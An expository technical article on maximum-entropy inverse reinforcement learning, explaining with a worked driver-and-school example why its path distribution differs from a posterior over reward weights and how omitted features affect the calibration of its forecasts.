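# Calibration of reward uncertainty in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning when features are missing

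## Learning what people value from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person values from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or course of action, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sorts the applications into two groups. In the first, a machine adopts the preferences it has inferred. For example, a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator's trade-offs among 24 features. In the second, the machine only predicts behaviour, such as which route a taxi driver will take or where a pedestrian will walk.

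The usual argument for inferring reward functions from behaviour is that people find them hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving has to put an exact number on each of these, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could do so with confidence. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the same reason. They also highlight the assumption that people act roughly optimally given their own preferences, which does not hold for someone who is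 still finding out which films he likes.

### The pieces of the problem

Most work in the field describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a driver, the stretch of road the car is on), a set of actions (the turns at the next junction), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and usually a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration, also called a path or trajectory, is one recorded course of behaviour. The learner is the program that infers the reward function. It is given the demonstrations and normally every part of the decision process except the reward function.

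To keep the search manageable, designers restrict the reward functions that the learner may consider, most often to linear ones. The designer picks k features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as travel time or the distance to the next car, and writes φ(s) for the list of their values in state s. The reward is then

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s),

or θ·φ(s) for short. The weights θ say how much each feature counts and in which direction. The reward of a path is the sum of the rewards of its states. The average total of a feature over the paths that a person or a policy takes is its feature expectation, and because the reward is linear, the expected reward of a policy is just θ·μ, where μ lists the policy's feature expectations.

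Abbeel and Ng learned such weights from demonstrations in a driving simulator. Its fifteen features recorded which lane the car was in, or on which side it had left the road, and the distance to the nearest car in the lane. In one demonstration, one of the authors drove carefully for two minutes. The reward function behind the controller they then selected had weights of −0.077 on collisions, −0.044 on leaving the road to the left and +0.032 on the right-hand lane. In another, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the weight on collisions was +0.234. No feature represented pedestrians or frequent lane changes, although Abbeel and Ng listed both among the things drivers weigh.

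Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms and encountered a problem that has occupied the field since: many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Their heuristic was to prefer a reward function that separated the observed policy as much as possible from worse ones. Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the true reward function and looked for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidate reward functions and assigned them probabilities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used satellite-positioning records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They noted that many distributions over paths match the same feature expectations, and chose the one with maximum entropy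 because it adds no preference among paths beyond what the match requires. Their method computes a path distribution, which gives the probabilities of paths under a fixed reward function, whereas Ramachandran and Amir compute a reward posterior, which gives the probabilities of reward functions given the demonstrations.

### From a best guess to a distribution

Most systems at real-world scale learn a single reward function. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite worldwide route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic as examples, and give two reasons for concern. First, several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well however many demonstrations the learner has, a point that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace back to Stuart Russell in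 1998. Second, the number of demonstrations is limited. A single reward function does not represent the uncertainty from either source. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two reward functions can agree on everything in the demonstrations and still recommend different actions in states that no demonstration reached. A system that has learned only one of them cannot detect this disagreement when it reaches such a state.

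Ramachandran and Amir use a toy problem to show why a learner should assign probabilities to reward functions instead of choosing one. An expert keeps returning to a state where the chosen action leads, by chance, either back to that state or to one of two others. The expert may value any of the three, and the recorded actions give no good reason to pick one. So the learner should start with a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before any demonstration. It then needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded actions if a given reward function were the expert's own. The likelihood favours actions that lead to high reward, and a rationality coefficient β sets how strongly, so an occasional mistake by the expert does not rule out a reward function. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior.

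Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that wants only to minimise expected loss does not need the whole posterior distribution over reward functions. It can average the reward functions under the posterior and act optimally for that average, so the spread around the average does not affect its actions. The spread matters when the learner plans cautiously or can ask someone questions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) base their argument for uncertain machines on these two uses. Their robot can avoid places where the candidate reward functions disagree, or ask for help. Bajgar and colleagues connect the same idea to three principles that Russell proposed in 2019, under which a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, the machine is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about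 them.

For a long time, computing reward posteriors for large problems took too much computation. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer knew of successes only in relatively simple environments, such as small decision processes with discrete states. Bajgar and colleagues have since computed approximate posteriors from the raw pixels of Atari games, so whether such posteriors can be trusted is becoming a practical question.

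### An unknown weight and an omitted feature

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the reward helps only if it falls in the right places. Their robot learned its job among grass and dirt paths and later encountered lava. In one version of the experiment, the robot's features included an indicator for lava. No lava appeared in training, so the weight on that indicator was undetermined, and a sensible posterior over it would be wide. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator. It still avoided lava because it worked from raw observations, in which lava differed from grass and dirt.

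These two versions point to two kinds of ignorance. A learner may have a feature in its set and not know the weight. Or the person may care about something that no reward function in the learner's set can express, and this is what "omitted feature" will mean from here on. (The lava in the harder version falls between the two, since the raw observations could still carry it.)

Recent work has made good progress on unknown feature weights. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person teaches a robot arm to carry coffee, keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot has a feature for distance to the laptop, but the person may be indifferent to that distance or may have been attending only to the cup. The method gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. When a coefficient is near zero, the demonstrations are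 equally probable under any value of that feature's weight, so they carry no information about the weight. The program flags features whose values vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them, tells the person which features these are, and requests new demonstrations.

A sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with choices between pairs of trajectories. Its method first flattens the posterior over the neglected weights, because the demonstrations had made that part of the posterior misleading. In simulation, after five questions, the resulting behaviour scored 13.0% higher on average than that of a standard method that kept the unedited posterior. The estimate of an unknown weight can therefore be wrong when the model of the demonstrator is wrong, but a question can still target the weight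 because the model includes it. Both methods need a list of candidate features to start from.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table. The robot's model of what people might want omits distance to the table, so an ordinary Bayesian learner treats the push as evidence about the features that the model does include. Bobu and colleagues argue that tracking uncertainty does not help here, because the calculation compares the hypotheses with one another and does not test whether any of them is correct.

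A guarantee from Abbeel and Ng shows that not knowing the reward weights can matter much less than missing features. Suppose the learner's policy has feature expectations μ within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. The difference in expected reward between the two policies is θ·(μ − μ_E), which is at most ε times the length of θ. The learner therefore does as well as the expert to within ε for any weights of length at most one, even if it knows nothing about them, at least in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If the true reward also contains a term that the features cannot express, Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the shortfall stays within a constant multiple of the term's maximum magnitude. That bound is reassuring when the term is small, but too loose to be useful when the term outweighs all the listed features.

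The reward posterior has the same gap. All of its probability lies on reward functions built from the designer's features. A reward function that gives weight to the omitted feature starts with probability zero, and updating multiplies that zero by a likelihood, so no number of demonstrations can raise it. The posterior therefore cannot be used to identify the missing feature. It might still show signs that something is missing, for example by staying wide as demonstrations accumulate, and a machine that acts more cautiously when its posterior is wide would then be cautious at the right time. But the posterior might instead narrow around a wrong answer. The central question is which of these happens and when, because that determines whether anyone can tell from the posterior that the person cares about something outside the feature set.

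### The driver and the school

For example, suppose a driver chooses a route each day while a learner watches. The learner records only one feature of each route, f, which is 1 if the route is fast and 0 if it is slow. The driver also cares about a second feature, g, which is 1 if the route passes a school and 0 if it does not. The driver's true reward is f − 2g, so passing a school lowers the reward twice as much as being fast raises it.

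The learner considers only reward functions of the form θf and infers the single weight θ. The true reward function is f − 2g, where g represents the school. Because the designer omitted g from the feature list, no value of θ makes θf equal to the true reward function. If the designer had included g and left its weight open, the learner would have had to infer that weight too, and the true reward function would have been one of the candidates, with a weight of 1 on f and −2 on g.

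Real drivers consider more than speed. When Ziebart and colleagues predicted taxi routes from expected travel time alone, the predictions shared an average of 72.4% of their distance with the routes drivers took. Their maximum-entropy model, which used 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns but no count of schools, reached 78.8%.

What a driver's choices reveal depends on which routes are on offer, so the example comes with two menus.

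| Menu | Route | f (fast) | g (passes the school) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-route | Fast, past the school | 1 | 1 |
| Two-route | Slow, clear of the school | 0 | 0 |
| Four-route | Fast, past the school | 1 | 1 |
| Four-route | Fast, clear of the school | 1 | 0 |
| Four-route | Slow, past the school | 0 | 1 |
| Four-route | Slow, clear of the school | 0 | 0 |

On the two-route menu, f (whether the route is fast) and g (whether it passes the school) always have the same value, so a driver who takes the slow road to avoid the school leaves the same record as one who prefers to go slowly. The four-route menu separates the two features by including a fast route that avoids the school. However, the learner records only f, so both fast routes are recorded as f = 1 and both slow ones as f = 0, whether or not they pass the school.

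## The maximum-entropy distribution over behaviour

The learner in the school example has only one fact about the driver, the average of f over the recorded trips. Suppose this average is 0.731, so that the driver takes a fast route on about 73 days in 100. Many habits fit this average. With four routes to choose from, the driver might divide the fast trips evenly between the two fast routes, or might make them all on the one that avoids the school. Ziebart and colleagues choose among such habits with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle leads to a formula for the probability of each path, in which the reward weights appear as a by-product.

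### From feature averages to path probabilities

Let τ stand for a path and F(τ) for the list of its feature totals, which is the sum of φ(s) over the states on the path. Let μ_E be the person's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging F over the demonstrations. The learner wants a distribution P over paths such that

Σ P(τ) F(τ) = μ_E and Σ P(τ) = 1,

where both sums run over all possible paths. Of the many distributions that meet these conditions, Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy,

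H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one path has all the probability, and log 4, or 1.386 nats, when four paths are equally likely.

The standard way to maximise something under constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. With θ for the multipliers on the features and λ for the multiplier on the sum of the probabilities, the learner looks for the point where the expression

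H(P) + θ·(Σ P(τ) F(τ) − μ_E) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

stops changing as P changes. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single path gives −log P(τ) − 1 + θ·F(τ) + λ = 0. Solving for P(τ), and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·F(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·F(τ)).

The derivation so far has not involved reward, but θ·F(τ) has the form of a linear reward summed along a path, so Ziebart and colleagues interpret the multipliers as reward weights. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that the reward is linear in the features because the constraint is. Under the formula, two paths with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.718 times as probable. There is no separate rationality coefficient, because the overall size of θ already determines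 how strongly choices favour higher reward. A driver who cares a lot about speed but chooses carelessly can therefore have the same θ as one who cares only a little and chooses carefully.

### Fitting the weights

The formula still needs numbers for θ. One way to find them is maximum likelihood: choose the weights that make the recorded paths as probable as possible. Averaged over the demonstrations, the logarithm of a path's probability is

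L(θ) = θ·μ_E − log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the list of feature expectations that the model predicts. The gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to adjust θ, is therefore

μ_E − Σ P(τ) F(τ),

or observed features minus predicted features. If the person drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. L has a single peak, so repeated small steps lead to it, and at the peak the gradient is zero and the predicted averages equal the observed ones. Maximum likelihood and maximum entropy thus arrive at the same weights.

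On the four-route menu, a learner that starts with θ = 0 predicts fast routes half the time. The observed average is 0.731, so the gradient is +0.231 and θ rises. It stops at θ = 1, where exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)) equals 0.731.

The number of paths in a road network grows exponentially with their length, so no program can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up exponentiated rewards to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road. These visits give the predicted features. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published versions of this calculation are only approximate, and Brian Ziebart confirmed this to them. An exact version recovered rewards better in their experiments.

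### Whole paths and single choices

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, from the previous section, assigns a probability to each action rather than to each path, according to how much reward the person could collect by acting optimally afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At A, the driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives each of the two options at A a probability of 50%, because they are equally good, so route 3 gets 50% and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The probabilities are different for the return trip from B to A.

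This affects inference as well as prediction. Suppose a driver uses all three routes equally often. The action-by-action model predicts route 3 on half of the trips, so a learner using that model would conclude from the observed third that the driver dislikes something about route 3. Ziebart and colleagues add that in such a model the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable one.

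Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on the Pittsburgh taxi records, in which 25 drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in about 13,000 trips over twelve weeks. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained the models on a fifth of the remainder and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination. Because the network had more than 300,000 road segments, they saved computation by fitting the maximum-entropy model within a fixed class of reasonably good paths. The comparison also included maximum-margin planning, which looks for weights that make the demonstrated route score better than the alternatives by a margin.

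| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action by action, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

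The maximum-entropy model is only 1 to 1.5 percentage points ahead of the action-by-action model in shared distance. The gap in log probability, in the last column, is bigger. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means that the maximum-entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times as much probability. It therefore forecasts better, but the three measures don't show whether its forecasts were as good as the model itself implied. That would require comparing the log probability with the model's own entropy.

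Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors. Their program learned one set of weights for all drivers from counts of roads and turns. The study reports these weights as penalties in seconds, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment on the route.

### Random outcomes and baseline behaviour

So far the driver has chosen the whole path, but chance often decides part of it, as when a robot's wheels slip. For such cases, the 2008 model multiplies exp(θ·F(τ)) by the probability of the chance events along the path. Osa and colleagues note that this describes a person who maximises the reward plus the logarithm of that probability, as if the person could choose how chance events turn out, with a larger penalty for less likely outcomes.

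In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can reach its goal by a safe two-step path or try a shortcut, which leads to the goal half of the time and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100. In the 2008 model, the agent can choose the shortcut's lucky outcome for a penalty of only log 2, or about 0.69, and the unlucky outcome has almost no probability because its reward is so low. If the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough, the model predicts that it will favour the shortcut, even though taking it actually leads to the bad state half of the time.

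Ziebart's later work corrected this by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices, given what the person knows when making them:

E[−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action a in state s at step t. (With discounting, each term also gets its discount factor.) The entropy of the whole path adds the randomness of the environment to this, so maximising it rewards actions whose outcomes are hard to predict. Gleave and Toyer derive the policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the features. It satisfies three equations:

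Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over the actions available in s. Ordinary planning would set V(s) to the largest Q. With the sum of exponentials, V(s) is also higher when there are several good options. In the three-route example, if each route has reward r, the road that splits has value log(exp(r) + exp(r)), which is r + log 2. That road is therefore chosen with probability two thirds at the first junction, and each route has probability one third overall. When transitions are deterministic, the causal version always agrees with the path formula.

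Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias and colleagues introduced in 2011, starts from a baseline distribution Q over paths and looks for the distribution P that departs from it least while matching the features. It measures the departure by relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)),

and the solution is P(τ) proportional to Q(τ) exp(θ·F(τ)). According to Arora and Doshi, the method accepts a match within a chosen tolerance and needs no model of the environment, because it works from paths that the learner samples by following a baseline policy. Snoswell and colleagues showed that the 2008 model solves the same kind of problem with a different baseline. Its Q contains only the chances of the environment, whereas Boularias and colleagues' also contains the baseline policy. If all paths have the same length, the 2008 model is relative-entropy learning with a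 baseline policy that picks actions at random.

Snoswell and colleagues present this as a rigorous justification of the 2008 formula for random environments, which originally rested on a heuristic argument. Gleave and Toyer's objection still applies, because the minimisation ranges over all distributions over paths, including some that would require control over chance, which no policy has.

### A distribution over paths, with one set of weights

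In every version above, the entropy is that of behaviour. The learner produces a probability for every trajectory and a single list of weights, θ. In a short abstract about the method, Ziebart and colleagues state the problem as maximising the entropy of the distribution over trajectories, subject to the feature-count constraints.

Two general accounts of the field describe the result as a distribution over reward functions. Arora and Doshi's survey introduces maximum-entropy methods as a way to obtain "a distribution over potential reward functions", although its next subsection correctly describes Ziebart and colleagues' method as recovering a distribution over trajectories. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write that the method "aims to find a distribution over reward functions that explains the expert's behavior". Their equations,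 however, maximise the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and choose one weight vector by maximum likelihood. Osa and colleagues, whose survey the textbook cites, make nearly the same argument for moving on from maximum-margin methods, but their alternative is "a distribution over behaviors".

The maximum-entropy equations contain no probability of θ, so they define a distribution over behaviour, not over reward functions. Suppose one learner has watched four trips, three of them fast, and another has watched 1,000 trips, 750 of them fast. Both have an observed average of 0.75, so both arrive at θ = log 3, or about 1.10, and at the same path distribution with the same entropy. But the first learner knows far less about the driver, so its distribution over reward functions would have to be wider. The spread of the path distribution reflects how variable the driver's behaviour is,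 and it would stay the same after a million trips with the same average. A machine that treated this spread as uncertainty about the reward would be as cautious with an erratic driver it had studied thoroughly as with an unfamiliar one.

In one sense, the formula does describe varying rewards. Osa and colleagues mention that the economist John Rust derived the same form of policy by modelling people who choose optimally while random shocks, which the observer cannot see, affect their choices. The shocks can be thought of as rewards that change from one decision to the next. But the modeller chooses the distribution of the shocks beforehand, and demonstrations do not narrow it. This distribution represents variation in the person, and θ is still a single estimate. Relative entropy can also produce a distribution over reward functions, but only when the learner applies it to reward functions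 instead of paths.

### What stays reliable when a feature is missing

The path distribution has a guarantee that still holds when features are omitted. The guarantee concerns the log loss, a standard score for forecasts. When a path occurs, the loss is −log of the probability that the forecast gave it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 1.386 nats.

Write P* for the maximum-entropy distribution. Its log loss on a path is

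−log P*(τ) = log Z(θ) − θ·F(τ).

The expected loss is the average of this expression over the paths that the person actually takes. The first term is a constant and the second depends on the path only through its features, so the average is log Z(θ) − θ·μ_E, which depends on the person's behaviour only through the feature averages μ_E. P* has the same feature averages as the person, so averaging over P* gives the same number. The average of −log P* over P* is by definition the entropy of P*, so the expected loss equals the entropy of the forecast, whatever features the designer left out.

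Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, use this equality to prove a stronger result, which they trace to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. The result concerns a game in which a forecaster announces a distribution and an opponent then picks the true one, constrained only by the feature averages. If the forecaster announces P*, the expected loss is H(P*) whatever the opponent does. If the forecaster announces anything else, the opponent can pick P* as the truth, which makes the expected loss higher than H(P*) because no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore minimises the worst-case loss. Grünwald and Dawid do not present this as a reason to adopt the principle, and they warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict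 with Bayesian updating.

The equality provides what *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) calls safety. A distribution is safe for a prediction task if its predictions turn out as good as one would expect if the distribution were true, even when it is not. Safety depends on the task. In one of the paper's examples, a decision maker knows that an event has a probability of 0.9 and observes a second variable that may be related to it in an unknown way. She can safely ignore the second variable and use 0.9 if her loss depends only on the event, but not if the bet on offer also changes with the second variable.

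For the path distribution, the equality covers log loss and the averages of the listed features. It requires the reward to be linear in the features, since otherwise the average loss would depend on more than the feature averages. Gleave and Toyer note that replacing the linear reward with a neural network, as many later systems do, also removes the original feature-matching justification, although it seems to work well in practice. The equality also requires the person to face the same choices when the forecast is scored as when the learner collected the demonstrations. Finally, the feature averages must be the person's true averages, but the learner has only a sample.

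The last condition is the most likely to fail in ordinary use, but the resulting error is easy to calculate. If the learner fits the averages μ̂ while the true ones are μ_E, the expected loss exceeds the forecast's entropy by θ·(μ̂ − μ_E). Suppose a learner on the four-route menu observes 40 trips, 80% of them by a fast route, which is an ordinary sampling error when the true figure is 73.1%. It sets θ to 1.386, which gives its forecast an entropy of 1.194 nats and an expected loss of 1.289, so it is overconfident by about 0.1 nats. Ziebart and colleagues point out that bounds on errors of this kind grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. They also cite Dudík and Schapire's result that allowing for a bounded error in the averages amounts to penalising large weights.

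The other versions of the method have a similar property. For the causal version without discounting, Gleave and Toyer's expression for the expected log-likelihood depends on the person's behaviour only through the feature averages, if the environment follows the known probabilities. The expected log loss on the person's actions is then the causal entropy. With a baseline Q, the expected loss can vary with the omitted features, but the improvement over the baseline is always D(P*‖Q).

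### The forecast on the four-route menu

Suppose the driver in the school example follows the exponential formula with the true reward f − 2g. The learner is given a menu of two fast and two slow routes, fits θ = 1, and assigns equal probability to the two routes in each pair. Someone who can see which route the driver takes then scores the forecast.

| Route | True reward | Driver's probability | Forecast | Log loss of the forecast |
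|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, past the school | −1 | 0.087 | 0.366 | 1.006 |
| Fast, clear of the school | 1 | 0.644 | 0.366 | 1.006 |
| Slow, past the school | −2 | 0.032 | 0.134 | 2.006 |
| Slow, clear of the school | 0 | 0.237 | 0.134 | 2.006 |

All four forecast probabilities are off by more than 0.1, but the forecast's expected loss still equals its entropy. The driver takes a fast route 73.1% of the time and a slow one 26.9% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.731 × 1.006 + 0.269 × 2.006, or 1.275 nats, which is also the entropy of the forecast. A model that included the school with the right weight would lose only 0.948 nats. Leaving out the feature adds 0.328 nats to the expected loss per trip, but the forecast's entropy already includes this increase because its probabilities are more spread out than they need to be.

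This vagueness also limits the forecaster's worst-case expected loss. Suppose another forecaster guesses, without evidence, that the driver avoids the school, and announces that driver's probabilities from the table. If the guess is right, the expected loss is 0.948 nats. But a driver with the reward f + 2g, who goes out of the way to pass the school, takes fast routes exactly as often as the first driver. For that driver, the same forecast has an expected loss of 2.471 nats. The maximum-entropy forecast has an expected loss of 1.275 nats for both drivers.

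A baseline could supply the missing information. Suppose the learner starts from a record of other drivers who use fast and slow routes equally but pass the school on only 11.9% of trips, whatever the speed. Multiplying these probabilities by exp(θf) with θ = 1 and normalising reproduces the driver's true distribution exactly, and the loss falls to 0.948. The reward function is still θf with the same weight, and all the information about the school is in the baseline. A machine that used only the reward function would not have that information.

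The guarantee does not cover questions about the school itself. The forecast puts the probability of passing the school at 50%, but the true figure is 11.9%. A machine that imitated the forecast would pass the school on half of its trips, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about reward fails here even though the features match. The forecast is also unreliable for predicting a single route. It gives each of the two fast routes a probability of 36.6%, but the true figures are 64.4% for the one that avoids the school and 8.7% for the other.

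Grünwald describes a forecaster in the Netherlands who announces a 50% chance of rain every day. She is approximately calibrated, because it rains there on about half of all days, but her forecasts are of little use. The learner has a similar problem that is harder to notice. Over thousands of trips, its average loss would settle at 1.275 nats, the entropy of its forecast, whether the driver avoided the school, sought it out or ignored it. Comparing the loss with the entropy therefore cannot reveal that g is missing.

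## Relative-entropy updating over reward functions

A learner can also minimise relative entropy over its beliefs about the weights, and the result is then a distribution over reward functions. The learner starts with a prior q(θ), and new information rules out some distributions over θ. Among the distributions p(θ) that satisfy the information, the learner chooses the one for which

D(p‖q) = Σ p(θ) log(p(θ)/q(θ))

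is smallest. (For weights that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) If the prior already satisfies the information, the minimum is zero and the learner's beliefs stay as they were.

Other measures of distance would give other updates, so the choice of relative entropy, D(p‖q), needs a defence. In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) look for a way of ranking distributions that meets three requirements. Information about one part of the space should not change the relative probabilities inside another part. The ranking should not depend on the coordinates that label the possibilities. And if two systems are known to be independent, updating them separately or together should give the same result. When the two systems are of the same kind, a family of measures meets these requirements, including the reversed version D(q‖p), and earlier critics had concluded that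 the requirements do not single out relative entropy. Caticha and Giffin reply that the same measure must apply to every system, because any two systems could turn out to be independent parts of a larger one. They choose D(p‖q) because it has been very successful in statistical mechanics. That success is weak evidence about how to infer preferences.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

A learner that watches behaviour needs a space that contains both the weights and the behaviour. Its prior over this space is q(x, θ) = q(θ) q(x | θ), where x is the behaviour it might record. Suppose it then records X. The information is that p(x) equals one at X and zero everywhere else. Relative entropy on the joint space splits into two parts:

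D(p(x, θ)‖q(x, θ)) = D(p(x)‖q(x)) + Σ p(x) D(p(θ | x)‖q(θ | x)).

The record fixes the first part. The second part cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero when p(θ | X) = q(θ | X). The updated distribution over the weights is therefore

p(θ) = q(θ) q(X | θ) / q(X),

which is Bayes' rule. Caticha and Giffin reach the same result with a separate multiplier for each possible value of x, and they credit the discovery to P. M. Williams in 1980. Their derivation also covers uncertain records. If a blurred photograph leaves the learner 80% sure that the car took the fast road, the updated distribution is 0.8 times the posterior for "fast" plus 0.2 times the posterior for "slow". Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule.

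There is an equivalent form that many programs use. The Bayesian posterior is the distribution p that minimises

Σ p(θ) [−log q(X | θ)] + D(p‖q),

the expected negative log likelihood plus the relative entropy to the prior. To see why, substitute Bayes' rule into D(p‖posterior). The result is the expression above plus log q(X), which does not depend on p, so the two have the same minimum. The first term favours weights that make the record probable and the second charges for moving away from the prior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its training objective in this way, with a penalty for violating first-order stochastic dominance, an ordering of whole distributions of outcomes, in the place of the log likelihood. Giving the first term less weight produces a tempered posterior, which is wider.

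### Three answers from one record

Suppose a driver chooses 100 times between a fast and a slow route and takes the fast one 60 times. The learner considers only three weights on speed (1, 0 and −1) and starts with a probability of one third for each. Under the exponential choice model, these weights predict that the driver will take the fast route 73.1%, 50% and 26.9% of the time, respectively.

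The record is 0.134 times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 0, and about 485 million times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = −1. With the uniform prior, Bayes' rule therefore gives a posterior of (0.118, 0.882, 0.000) for θ = 1, 0 and −1. The minimisation gives the same answer. Keeping the uniform prior makes the objective 77.32 nats, all from the first term, which measures fit to the record. Certainty that θ = 0 makes it 70.41 nats, with 69.31 from the first term and 1.10 from the second, which measures divergence from the prior. The posterior gives the minimum of 70.29 nats, with 69.55 from the first term and 0.74 from the second.

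The learner could instead treat the record as information about an average, as the maximum-entropy method does with paths, and require that the predicted share of fast trips, averaged over θ, equal 0.6. The distribution closest to the prior that meets this constraint has p(θ) proportional to exp(λs(θ)), where s(θ) is the share that θ predicts. Solving for λ gives λ = 3.03, and the resulting distribution is (0.574, 0.285, 0.141).

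A learner that imposes the same average on the joint space of θ and a single choice gets yet another answer. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (Caticha, 2008) gives the general formula for this kind of update, which reduces to Jeffrey's rule here because the choice has only two outcomes. One fast choice would move the prior to (0.487, 0.333, 0.179), and one slow choice would move it to (0.179, 0.333, 0.487). Mixing these in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4 gives (0.364, 0.333, 0.303), which is barely different from the prior.

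| Update | 10 trips, 6 fast | 100 trips, 60 fast | 1,000 trips, 600 fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | (0.424, 0.519, 0.057) | (0.118, 0.882, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) |
| Average constrained over θ | (0.574, 0.285, 0.141) | (0.574, 0.285, 0.141) | (0.574, 0.285, 0.141) |
| Average constrained over θ and one choice | (0.364, 0.333, 0.303) | (0.364, 0.333, 0.303) | (0.364, 0.333, 0.303) |

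Only the Bayesian posterior narrows as trips accumulate, because only the likelihood depends on the number of trips. If 60% of trips continue to be fast, each further trip multiplies the odds of θ = 1 against θ = 0 by about 0.98 on average, so after a thousand trips the odds are close to zero. The two constraints include the 0.6 but not the sample size. Extending the joint space to all 100 choices does not narrow the result if the constraint still fixes only their expected total. The update then gives (0.558, 0.291, 0.151). An expected total of 60 can be a weighted average over a driver who takes 73 fast trips and one who takes 50, whereas an observed count of 60 is evidence against both.

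Each of the three answers is correct for a different question. The Bayes' rule answer is correct if the learner has watched a single driver 100 times. Suppose instead that 100 drivers, with weights drawn independently from the prior, make one choice each and 60 go fast. For a driver picked at random from the 100, ordinary conditioning gives exactly (0.364, 0.333, 0.303). It would give the same answer if 60% of a million drivers went fast, because the learner has seen each driver only once. If a large fleet of drivers, with weights drawn the same way, makes many trips each and goes fast 60% of the time overall, the distribution for a random member is close to (0.574, 0.285, 0.141).

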